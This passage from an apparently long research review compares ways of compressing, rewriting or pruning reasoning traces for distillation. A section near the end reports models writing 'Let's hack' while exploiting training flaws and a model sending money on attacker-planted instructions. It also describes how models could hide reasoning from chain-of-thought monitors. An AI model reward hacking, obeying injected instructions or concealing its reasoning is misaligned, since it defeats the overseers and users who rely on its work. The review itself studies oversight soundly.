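Accuracy also fell on subjects outside the training data. On a group of everyday-reasoning tests, compression by Llama-70B lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 5.7 points and gpt-oss-20B's by 6.6. After training on raw traces, both students nearly always finished within the output limit. Griot and colleagues recommend raw traces for any student that does so, and for medical work. They consider the accuracy loss from compression negligible only in the remaining cases.

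Mathematics was the one clear exception to the advantage of raw traces. With LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.8% on mathematics after training on raw traces from the Qwen teacher, 58.1% after training on Llama-70B's compressed versions and 54.6% after training on Ministral's. With full fine-tuning, the scores were 67.1%, 70.2% and 68.1%, and the differences were close to the margin of error.

The cause was probably the limit on output length. Griot and colleagues stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens, and a student still calculating at that point got no credit. Llama students trained on raw traces hit the limit on 15.4% of all test questions with LoRA and 6.1% with full fine-tuning, mostly during long symbolic calculations. Those trained on compressed traces almost never did. The exception also disappeared with the gpt-oss teacher, whose raw traces are about half as long. A higher limit might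 have restored the lead of the raw traces with the Qwen teacher too, but would have required even more tokens per answer.

### How far a rewriter can depart from the original

A compressed trace can keep the teacher's steps but drop some words, or it can be a new text that reaches the same result. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to shorten traces at four levels of intervention. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the shortened traces with LoRA.

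One of the paper's examples asks how much energy a 1 kg mass needs to accelerate from 2 to 6 m/s. At the lightest level, Gemini could only trim words, so it dropped the connecting words but kept all five original step headings and every calculation. At the next level, it could edit, delete or merge steps, and produced a short introduction and two numbered calculations. At the third level, it could fuse the key information into new statements, and wrote a single paragraph. At the heaviest level, it discarded the original structure and filled in a fixed framework with headings such as "Analysis", "Reflection" and "Summary".

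All four versions reach 16 joules. The heaviest rewrite also states firmly but wrongly that this change in energy is the same for all inertial observers. An observer moving alongside at 2 m/s would see the mass go from rest to 4 m/s, a change of 8 joules. The original was already muddled on this point, and the rewrite's tidy headings make the mistake look more authoritative.

To check that the levels differed, Lyu and colleagues measured the share of each rewrite that repeated the original word for word in runs of at least five tokens. The median share fell from about two-thirds at the lightest level to about 4% at the heaviest.

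They used two kinds of training data. The short traces were 5,000 examples from a dataset that Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) built in *NaturalReasoning* with responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Because that is an ordinary chat model, the original traces were already fairly orderly. The table shows the Llama student's accuracy after training on them, with Gemini's target set at half the original length.

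| Training traces | Mathematics (%) | General questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.1 | 35.4 |
| Words trimmed | 68.1 | 38.2 |
| Steps edited | 58.8 | 40.6 |
| Steps fused | 58.0 | 22.9 |
| Structure replaced | 49.4 | 43.4 |

Mathematics accuracy falls as the rewriter disturbs more of the structure. Length explains part of this, because Gemini didn't keep to its target. With a target of 50%, it kept 76% of the text when it could only trim words, and about 60% when editing or fusing. But disturbing the steps lowered accuracy even when little text was removed. With a target of 90%, all three methods kept between 93% and 94% of the text, and the student scored 66.9% after trimming, 59.0% after editing and 61.8% after fusing.

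Lyu and colleagues think that a mathematical derivation depends on exact intermediate values, so a small disruption affects every later step. In their example, a student model is asked for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0), where f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). After training on trimmed traces, the student substituted the three values and got 14/3. After training on the fixed framework, it skipped the arithmetic and answered that the whole sum was undefined because f is undefined at x = 2.

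A separate test with pruning programs, which delete parts of a trace and write nothing new, supports the same conclusion. Mathematics accuracy was 33.3% with one program set to keep half the material. It rose to 60.8% when Lyu and colleagues prevented the same program from deleting numbers, operators and other mathematical symbols.

The general questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions from many academic subjects. On these, the heaviest rewriting did better than the lightest for both main students. Lyu and colleagues describe the heavy rewriting as removing noise, since many lines of reasoning can support the answer to such a question. The results are more mixed than their summary suggests. The Llama student scored only 22.9% with fused traces, far below the original, although it scored 43.0% with a target of 90%.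 In a check on Qwen2.5-7B, trimming, editing and fusing all came within a point of the original.

The gains may have come from a better teacher as well as from cleaner text. At the heaviest level, Gemini's instructions were to write a superior replacement from scratch, using the old trace only as a reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash is probably a stronger model than the one that wrote the originals.

The long traces came from the dataset of 817 difficult mathematics problems in *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025). R1 and other models wrote many of the solutions, and human experts contributed others. With these traces, the four levels no longer followed the same order. At half length the Llama student scored between 20.9% and 23.9% on mathematics at every level, compared with 27.1% with the originals, and trimming did worst. Two of the three mathematics tests have fewer than 50 questions each,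 so differences of a few points mean little. Only the short traces therefore support the claim that mathematics needs light editing.

Rewriting long traces also introduced mistakes. An AI judge compared samples of 100 rewritten traces per level with the originals and found the same final answer in 94% of the trimmed traces and 86% of those in the fixed framework, the heaviest rewrite. Lyu and colleagues regard this agreement as high, but about one in seven of the heaviest rewrites reached a different answer.

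Lyu and colleagues recommend care with mathematics and more freedom with general, knowledge-heavy questions, but in *Compress-Distill*, Griot and colleagues found their largest losses in medicine, which depends heavily on knowledge. The amount of shortening may explain the difference. The compressors in *Compress-Distill* left between 9% and 21% of the text, and a rewrite that keeps half has far more room for facts.

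### Whether short training traces lead to short answers

Much of the case for compression depends on students writing briefly after training on brief traces, and Griot and colleagues found that they do. After training on Llama-70B's versions of the Qwen traces, the median student trace was between 1,004 and 1,085 characters long in every configuration, whether the student had 0.8 or 20 billion parameters. After training on raw traces, the medians ranged from about 4,200 to 13,000 characters. The fully fine-tuned 0.8B student was an exception, failing to stop on 23.1% of questions.

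Lyu and colleagues found something similar with short originals but not with long ones. When Gemini aimed to halve the LIMO traces, the Llama student's mathematics outputs were mostly longer than after training on the originals. They were 113% of that length with trimmed traces, 122% with edited ones, 131% with fused ones and 78% with the fixed framework. On general questions, which were easier to answer briefly, the range was 89% to 111%. Only the tightest setting for fused traces, labelled 35%, made outputs much shorter, reducing those in mathematics to 61%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that when the original traces are long, students keep verbose habits even if they are trained on concise versions.

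The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Griot and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues, short traces | Lyu and colleagues, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 283,000 | 5,000 | 817 |
| Writer of the originals | two large reasoning models | a chat model | several models and human experts |
| Share of text kept | 9–21% on average | targets of 35–90% | targets of 35–90% |
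| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Learning rate with LoRA | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Students at the start | three base models and one reasoning model | instruction-tuned | instruction-tuned |
| Did outputs shorten with the traces? | yes | roughly | mostly not |

The long-trace students had very little training. Four passes over 817 examples, with 64 examples per update, come to about 50 updates, and the learning rate was a tenth of what Griot and colleagues used with LoRA. The students' traces also remained long, since half of a trace of thousands of tokens is still several times as long as any in the compressed sets of *Compress-Distill*, and it can still contain the same repeated checking and restarting.

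Other experiments support the idea that the amount of training matters. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine instruction-tuned models on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 raw R1 traces in mathematics. After training on 8,000 traces, the Qwen models corrected themselves in about 75% of their answers, up from under 5%. The answers were much longer and less accurate than before training, and even a 14B model's accuracy fell from 50% to 45%. On simple arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B went from about 600 tokens per answer to 3,600 and lost 30% in accuracy. With more examples, the answers became shorter and more accurate again. Luo and colleagues suspect that students first copy the surface of a long trace and learn its underlying structure later. LIMO has a tenth as many examples as their smallest set, so the students that Lyu and colleagues trained on it may have copied only the surface.

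A student's previous habits matter less, judging by gpt-oss-20B, which was already a reasoning model but still learned to write briefly from the compressed traces in *Compress-Distill*. *Thinkless* (2025) reports that a reasoning model learned to give short responses from about 97,000 examples, with some possible loss of performance. There is no dispute when the original traces are short. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), students trained on school mathematics traces with 30% of the tokens removed wrote 134 tokens on average instead of 189.

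None of these experiments varied only the number of compressed long traces, which would show why their results disagree. For now, the most likely reason is the size of the training set, so a developer with only a few hundred compressed traces may not get shorter outputs.

The size of the training set also affects whether raw traces are the right standard of comparison. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that students of up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long traces, but the 0.8B student in *Compress-Distill* did better with raw traces in every run. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier findings in favour of short traces came from sets of around 8,000 examples, the range in which their own students' performance fell most. Ye and colleagues raised accuracy on the AIME from 16.5% to 57.1% with only 817 examples,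 but their student had 32 billion parameters. With a small student and a small training set, raw traces may be worse for both accuracy and cost.

### Shorter traces and human readers

Neither Griot and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues asked people whether the shorter traces were easier to read. Their rewriting prompts focused on length and content. Ministral's compressed traces are roughly 100 words long, the limit Bhambri and colleagues set for the summaries their raters found clear. Many of the compressed traces may well be readable too, but that is a guess based on their length.

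Both studies used AI judges instead. Griot and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B check whether each compressed trace agreed with its original, and it found full agreement in 98% of cases. They also instructed it to score clarity from 1 to 5 but published no clarity scores.

Lyu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each rewritten trace with a pruned version of the original and judge which was more coherent and easier to follow. At half length, the trimmed traces, which had been the best for mathematics, won 12% of their comparisons. The edited traces and those in the fixed framework each won 41%, and the fused ones won 52%. If human readers made the same judgements, a developer choosing among the short traces would again have to choose between accuracy and readability. However, Gemini also wrote the rewrites, and it may favour its own prose over the trimmed traces, where it could only delete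 words.

Pruning shows most clearly that short traces aren't always readable. After a program removed half the words from the energy example, the trace began "Step Identify formula kinetic The kinetic (KE) of is".

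## The view that cleaned traces can teach better than raw ones

Students in *Compress-Distill* usually lost accuracy when trained on shorter traces. Other researchers think a developer can avoid this loss, and even improve on raw traces, by choosing carefully what to remove. A student trained on R1's trace about the round table, for instance, practises arriving at the wrong totals as well as the right one. On this view, raw traces teach well despite their dead ends, and a cleaned trace of any length should teach better if it keeps the useful steps.

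Some evidence suggests that dead ends harm a model while it is reasoning. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) cites experiments in which the share of failed steps in a trace predicted accuracy more reliably than the trace's length did, and in which removing those steps made the later reasoning more accurate. These results don't settle what belongs in training data, because a student will make mistakes of its own and may need examples of how to recover from them.

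### Traces reconstructed from the answer

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, 2026) compared R1's raw traces with traces that another model wrote for the same questions. They took 20,000 questions from OpenThoughts, a public collection of R1's traces and answers in mathematics, science, programming and logic, and split them in half. On one half they trained a writer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to predict R1's trace t from the question q and the answer a, using the loss −log p(t | q, a). The answer is the text that R1 addresses to the user after its trace. In the published examples it is a short worked solution, so the writer received more than a bare result. The writer then produced traces for the other half without access to R1's.

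The reconstructed traces are post-hoc explanations, but they look very different from the ones GPT-4o-mini wrote about Stine Bosse. They imitate R1's style and average 6,021 tokens, against 6,131 for the raw traces. When the researchers prompted Qwen to write such traces without training it first, it produced about 1,040 tokens.

The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows their accuracy in percent on MATH500 (500 competition problems), JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

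| Training data | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | LiveCodeBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 11.7 |
| Reconstructed traces | 74.1 | 62.0 | 33.2 | 25.2 | 29.1 | 8.6 |
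| Raw traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

On MATH500, students trained on reconstructed traces beat those trained on summaries by 11.1 points (Qwen) and 16.2 points (Llama). Post-hoc explanations can therefore teach mathematics far better than Bhambri and colleagues' tests of short ones might suggest.

The lead over raw traces is much less certain. It is 1.9 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama, and with 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. MATH500 is also a poor test for the Qwen student, which scored 71.2% before any fine-tuning and gained only a point from raw traces. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its original training had already targeted this benchmark. Qwen had more to learn on JEEBench, where raw traces raised its score by 15.4 points and reconstructed traces by 4.9. Across both students and all three tests, reconstructed traces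 led to higher scores than raw traces in three comparisons and lower scores in the other three.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the wins to removing noise. They say R1's raw traces often backtrack and run into dead ends, while a writer that knows the answer produces clean forward reasoning. One of their own examples casts doubt on this. A platoon has 2 soldiers left over when split into brigades of 7 or of 12, and the question is how many soldiers to add so that both splits come out even. The reconstructed trace first suggests that the answer depends on the platoon's size and computes −2 for a platoon of 86. It corrects this to 82, checks platoons of 2, 86 and 170, then returns to the wording of the question. Near the end it includes the false equation 84 + (84 − 2) = 82. The writer in this example had learned from a weaker model's traces, so the traces behind the best scores may be tidier.

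The reconstructed traces probably contain some detours, because the loss trained the writer to reproduce R1's traces, detours included. They are also 98% as long as the raw ones, so other text must have replaced any dead ends that disappeared. The researchers measured the traces' length and their word overlap with the originals, but neither measure shows how many dead ends remain.

The reconstructed traces had another advantage, because their writer had learned from 10,000 R1 traces that the raw-trace students were not trained on. Some of what it learned could have reached the students trained on its traces. The source of the writer's training mattered. When it learned from a 1.5B model's traces instead of R1's, and was again given only questions and answers, both students did worse on all three tests than with raw traces.

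Showing a writer the answer can also spoil a trace. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only whether the model writing the traces saw the answer. Training on traces written with the answer in view lowered the student's MATH500 score by 16.2 points. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early instead of deriving it, and instructing the writer to derive it first recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The writer that Zhang and colleagues trained may have avoided this problem because it imitated traces that R1 had written before reaching an answer. In the 2026 experiment, even traces written without the answer left accuracy almost unchanged, at 95.1% compared with 95.2% before training, so the experiment is better evidence about avoiding damage than about improving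 a student.

These traces wouldn't help a developer who wants readable training data, because a 6,000-token text full of R1's hesitations is probably about as tiring to read as R1's original.

### Rewriting traces to suit the difficulty

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning, Big Gains*, cleaned raw traces by matching their length to the difficulty of the question. They gave R1 each question with its long trace and asked it to judge the difficulty and rewrite the trace in a suitable outline. For a simple question, the outline has an analysis, an approach and a summary. For a moderately complex one, it adds a reflection on the initial approach and an improvement. For a highly complex one, R1 has to split the problem into parts, reflect on each and then combine them. The rewritten traces average 720 tokens, about a tenth of the originals' length. Their headings and fixed order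 probably make them fairly readable, and those for harder questions still include reflection, as a planned step.

The main comparison paired the same 25,000 questions with either raw or rewritten traces. The table shows each student's average accuracy in percent over 11 tests, most of them in math.

| Student | Raw traces | Rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.3 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.7 | 43.6 |
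| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.5 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0 | 27.9 |

All six students were more accurate when trained on the rewritten traces, and they took less time to generate answers. Taken at face value, this is the best result for cleaning in any of these experiments.

However, the training setup may have put raw traces at a disadvantage. The published settings limit each training sequence to 8,192 tokens. Raw traces in this collection average 6,801 tokens, so many must exceed that limit. If the same limit applied to them, the students learned from many traces that were cut off before the end.

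Some of the scores suggest a problem of this kind. After training on raw traces, the 1.5B student solved 84.4% of the school word problems in GSM8K but only 3.1% of the questions in SAT Math, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score higher. The student probably failed to finish its answers or give them in the expected form. SAT Math and a set of science questions account for nearly three-quarters of this student's overall gap between raw and rewritten traces.

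The raw traces were also a weak baseline, because the 7B student learned very little from them. On the ten tests for which Wu and colleagues also give the untrained model's scores, the model averaged 53% before training, 52% after training on raw traces and 56% after training on rewritten ones. On MATH500, both trained versions scored under 67%, well below the 82.6% that the researchers quote from another report for the untrained model.

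In a larger experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a 32B student on 100,000 rewritten traces. It averaged 75.7% on five tests, against 74.6% for the 32B student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The two students learned from different questions as well as different traces, so the result doesn't prove that 100,000 cleaned traces are better than 800,000 raw ones, though it is sometimes quoted as proof. The paper also gives two scores for DeepSeek's student on the 2024 AIME, 72.6% in a table and 48.0% in the text.

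Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*. They had Claude Sonnet 4 compress 1,000 curated traces while keeping the essential reasoning. A student built on Qwen2.5-32B averaged 60.1% on three tests after training on the compressed traces, compared with 73.5% after training on the originals. They allowed raw traces of up to 20,000 tokens, which fits the suspicion that a tighter limit hurt training on raw traces in the earlier experiment. The two experiments also used different students and numbers of examples, so the limit may not fully explain the difference in results.

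*Less is More Tokens* (2025) describes another difficulty-based method, but the only benefit it reports is shorter reasoning, by up to 30% in mathematics with no loss of accuracy.

### Deleting checks and detours

A developer can also clean a trace by deleting passages and leaving the rest as the teacher wrote it. Hwang and colleagues removed the middle of each trace, about 20% of the tokens overall, because they often saw repeated checks and backtracking there. The 32B student's average rose from 73.5% to 75.2%. When they kept the same number of steps but chose them at random, the average fell to 70.9%, so the gain doesn't come from shortening alone.

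The improvement is small, and nearly all of it comes from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 questions. But accuracy also rose by 0.6 to 1.7 points in three other comparisons with students of 4 and 8 billion parameters. *EPiC* had reported no loss from a similar cut, so the middle of a long trace seems largely dispensable. Removing it doesn't make the trace readable, though, because the reader has to guess how the argument got from the opening to the end.

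Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, chose what to delete by its role in the argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated the reasoning steps in each raw trace from connecting remarks such as "Now I need to check", and linked each step to the earlier ones it depended on. The researchers then gave each removable step a score:

score = PPL(text without the step) − PPL(text with the step)

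Perplexity (PPL) is high when a model assigns a low probability to a text. The researchers calculated it with the student model before fine-tuning. A step gets a low score if the surrounding text is almost as easy to predict without it, so they removed the lowest-scoring steps first. They applied the method to the whole trace, to the derivation only, or to the verification only, where the teacher checks its work.

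All versions used the same roughly 17,000 questions. The students were two models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. The table shows their average accuracy in percent on five sets of tests.

| Steps removed | Llama-8B student | Qwen-7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw traces) | 57.7 | 57.0 |
| Some verification steps (three settings) | 53.6–57.1 | 57.3–59.0 |
| All verification steps | 62.9 | 63.0 |
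| All derivation steps | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| All steps | 10.4 | 18.1 |

Removing every verification step raised the students' accuracy by 5.2 and 6.0 points and shortened their outputs by 6% and 10%, so the gain was mainly in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that small models need less redundant traces, and that shortening traces alone doesn't help.

The results for partial removal don't fit this explanation well. If checks were simply noise, removing some of them should have helped both students, but the Llama student did worse at all three settings than it did with raw traces. Also, about three-quarters of the gain from complete removal comes from two mathematics competitions with roughly 100 questions in total.

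The choice of students also limits the result. Both had already learned to check their work from DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, and they still wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer after training on traces with no checks. A student that had never seen verification might not do as well. The extra training may even have harmed these students whichever traces they were given, and the pruned traces may only have done less damage. Wu and colleagues measured 92.8% on MATH500 for the Qwen student as DeepSeek released it. In the pruning experiment, the same student scored 82.8% after training on raw traces and 86.0% after training on traces without verification, though the test settings may differ.

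A further test removed only the connecting remarks from the verification passages, and average accuracy fell to about 31%. Both students scored 2.5% on one competition but 28.3% on the AIME, which is harder. A fault in how they presented their answers would explain that pattern better than a loss of reasoning ability, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that phrases which help a reader also help the student.

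### The case for keeping some detours

In *R1-Compress*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) deliberately kept the checks and even the mistakes in raw traces. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct shortened each trace one passage at a time, writing eight versions of every passage. The longest versions were discarded, and a second model chose from the rest the one most likely to follow from the text so far.

This method shortened outputs but reduced accuracy. A 14B student trained on the compressed traces scored 84.8% on MATH500, compared with 88.0% for one trained on raw traces, and its outputs were 11% shorter. With a 32B student, compression lowered the MATH500 score by only 0.6 points but lowered the AIME score from 50.7% to 43.3%. The researchers kept 2,513 of the initial 5,000 examples for the compressed set, so if the raw-trace students trained on more, part of the loss could come from having fewer examples.

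Wang and colleagues kept the detours because two older methods that removed more of them had done worse. They counted words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm" as signs of reflection, and compared the counts with the accuracy of the 14B student on MATH500:

| Training traces | Reflection words per trace | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 18.7 | 88.0 |
| Compressed passage by passage | 14.6 | 84.8 |
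| Shortened with CoT-Valve | 8.4 | 77.4 |
| Compressed whole with C3oT | 0.2 | 65.8 |

CoT-Valve shortens reasoning by adjusting the parameters of the model that generates it, and C3oT has a model compress the entire trace at once. The student scored 79.8% before any fine-tuning, and lower after fine-tuning with either method.

The trend is the opposite of what the noise account predicts, but the methods differ in more than reflection. When the researchers applied C3oT to 3,620 traces, only 442 kept the original answer, so the student learned either from mostly altered answers or from far fewer examples. Either could explain its low score. The word count also doesn't show whether a recheck was a useful correction or pointless.

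*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) raises a different problem for the noise account. It compares students trained on correct traces with students trained on incorrect ones, and concludes that correctness isn't the main factor limiting this kind of distillation. If an incorrect trace can still teach useful reasoning, a dead end inside a correct trace is unlikely to do much harm just by being wrong. It could still waste the student's effort or teach the student to ramble.

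### Simpler traces for very small students

The noise account is most plausible for very small students, which have the least capacity to learn complicated reasoning. Li and colleagues trained ten students on solutions to the same mathematics problems, drawn from a set of 7,500. The long traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, and the short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The table shows the students' average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics tests.

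| Student | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and all five larger students did better with long ones. However, the short traces came from a different teacher and weren't cleaned versions of the long ones, so the students may have responded to that teacher's style or choice of method as well as to the absence of detours.

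Li and colleagues also compared two teachers that were chat models, not reasoning models. The 0.5B student scored 16.9% after learning from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 20.4% after learning from the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They think that small students learn best from text close to what they would already write. They also found that mixing one long trace with every four short ones worked better than using either kind alone, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9% with this mix. A little backtracking therefore seems to help even a student that learns poorly from long traces alone.

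In later experiments by Luo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B got worse after training on 8,000 raw traces but was slightly above its starting accuracy after 32,000. Two smaller students had still not recovered after 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B had fallen from 14% to 11%, and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

They attribute the damage to errors that build up over a long answer. If a student gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, a 20-step solution will be entirely correct 82% of the time, and a 100-step solution only 37% of the time. Checking is supposed to catch these mistakes, but a student that has learned to write "wait" without learning to check only adds more steps. The students' losses on simple arithmetic, which requires no special knowledge or strategy, support this explanation.

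Luo and colleagues found that raw traces can harm a very small student. They compared the student with itself before training, so their experiments don't show that short traces would have been better. Wu and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing two versions of each trace, both written by R1, on the same questions. Their 0.5B student gained 8.6 points from the rewritten traces, but their 14B student gained 9.9, so the benefit wasn't specific to small models.

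*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) treats it as established that small students learn better from short solutions and that even a little long-trace data hurts them, citing both Li and colleagues and Luo and colleagues. The 0.8B student in *Compress-Distill* is a clear exception, perhaps because it had plenty of training data or because it is newer than the small students that failed to recover.

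Mixing response types according to the difficulty of the question can give a student simpler material without shortening every trace. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that training on shorter traces severely reduced accuracy, while training on such a mixture raised it by 0.6 points over full traces. The student trained on the mixture also wrote half as many tokens. For a student under 3 billion parameters and a few thousand examples, a mixture is probably safer than using raw traces alone or trying to remove every detour.

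## The view that readable reasoning is worth some accuracy

Most of these experiments judge training traces by the student's accuracy, and some also count the tokens it writes. Neither measure reflects whether a person can follow the trace. Researchers who work on AI oversight think readability should count, because a readable trace can give early warning of what a model is about to do. Some want developers to give up a little performance to keep that warning.

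### Reading a trace to catch misbehaviour

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They propose that developers run a monitor, a program that reads a model's reasoning trace (also called its "chain of thought") and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block an action or review it more closely. Models have written "Let's hack" when exploiting flaws in their training tasks. One wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" when it followed instructions planted by an attacker. A monitor that checked only the transfer might classify it as an ordinary payment.

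One reason to expect such admissions is the way language models work. While a model computes one token, information moves through its layers in only one direction, so the model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down and reading it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only out of habit, which is less dependable. Neither reason guarantees that people will understand the text, but models learn from human writing and so far mostly use words in their usual senses.

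Korbak and colleagues present monitoring as one imperfect safeguard among several, since a model can leave the incriminating part of its reasoning out of the trace. They still suggest that developers weigh how easily traces can be monitored against other goals. For example, if traces become harder to monitor during training, a developer might prefer an earlier version of the model.

The argument is stronger for some distilled students than for others. Korbak and colleagues expect the most severe harms to require advanced capabilities, which a 1-billion-parameter student that answers questions about employment dates doesn't have. But an attacker could trick even a small student into sending money if it operates websites.

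In 2026 several organisations warned that traces were becoming less useful for oversight. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some changes of architecture increased how much models can do without writing a trace, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase their control over what a trace contains. OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale. Distillation always uses model-generated data, so a student might also gain some control over its trace, though small students may not behave like the models in that study. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing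 its work*, covered a dispute over whether an OpenAI model was already doing more of its reasoning out of sight.

### How DeepSeek made R1 easier to read

DeepSeek worked on readability mainly to please its users, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The company fine-tuned R1-Zero's base model on a few thousand readable traces instead of continuing from R1-Zero itself, which mixed English and Chinese.

DeepSeek made these starter traces from R1-Zero's output. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of several thousand problems, and DeepSeek discarded those with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the rest in a natural, conversational style. A language model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek favoured traces that began by making sense of the problem, used the first person, and kept reflection and verification. As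 a result, R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

Next came reinforcement learning with an additional reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

An English trace with 100 Chinese words out of 1,000 would score 0.9, and the researchers added this score to the reward for a correct answer. The formula measures only one part of readability, since fluent English nonsense would get the maximum score.

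The table shows scores in percent at four stages. CNMO, like the AIME, is a mathematics competition, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Test | R1-Zero | After starter traces | After training with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
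| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The model in the second column, trained on the starter traces, scored 19 points below R1-Zero on one mathematics competition and 30 below on the other. But R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, while this model had only imitated a few thousand examples. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. This stage was in effect a distillation, with R1-Zero as the teacher and cleaned-up traces as the data. Measuring how the clean-up affected accuracy would require training the same base model on R1-Zero's unedited traces for the same problems, and the table has no such model. The final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on two of the five tests, but by then it had learned from a great deal of other data, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the clean-up either.

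In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek isolated the effect of the language reward by giving further reinforcement learning to a 7B student distilled from R1, once with the reward and once without. The reward kept the student's traces from drifting into mixed languages, as they did without it. The rewarded student did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. This is the clearest evidence of how much accuracy DeepSeek gave up for readability, and the loss was small, although the evidence comes from one student and covers only one aspect of readability.

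DeepSeek also filtered the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples that it later used to train both R1 and its distilled students, dropping traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The raw R1 traces that Bhambri and colleagues' raters found tiring therefore came from a model whose developers had already tried to make its reasoning readable. R1 still sometimes mixes languages, according to Nature Asia's press release on the version of the report published in *Nature*. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* also reports nonsensical phrases in R1's traces, but other researchers dispute this finding.

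### Keeping to one language

If a language reward lowers performance, mixing languages may be helping the model. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* by restricting the script in which models could reason. They used logic puzzles, written in six languages, about islanders who each always lie or always tell the truth. A program blocked every character outside the chosen script while the model wrote its trace, but not while it wrote its answer. Limiting the trace to Latin or Chinese characters raised accuracy in some cases, by up to 110% in relative terms.

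A model doesn't necessarily reason best in the language of the question. A model limited to Latin characters can still mix English and French, but it has to abandon Arabic even when the question is in Arabic. The researchers also found that the models' internal representations leaned towards the Latin script. The restriction probably helped by pushing models into the languages they handle best. An English reader may then get a trace that is both more accurate and more readable, while an Arabic speaker may have to choose between accuracy and readability.

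Distillation seems to make mixing worse. Wang, Lange and colleagues identified the language of each line in a trace and calculated the entropy of the mixture, which is zero when every line is in the same language. They compared three students distilled from R1 with the models from which the students had started:

| Student | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14B | 0.10 | 0.18 |
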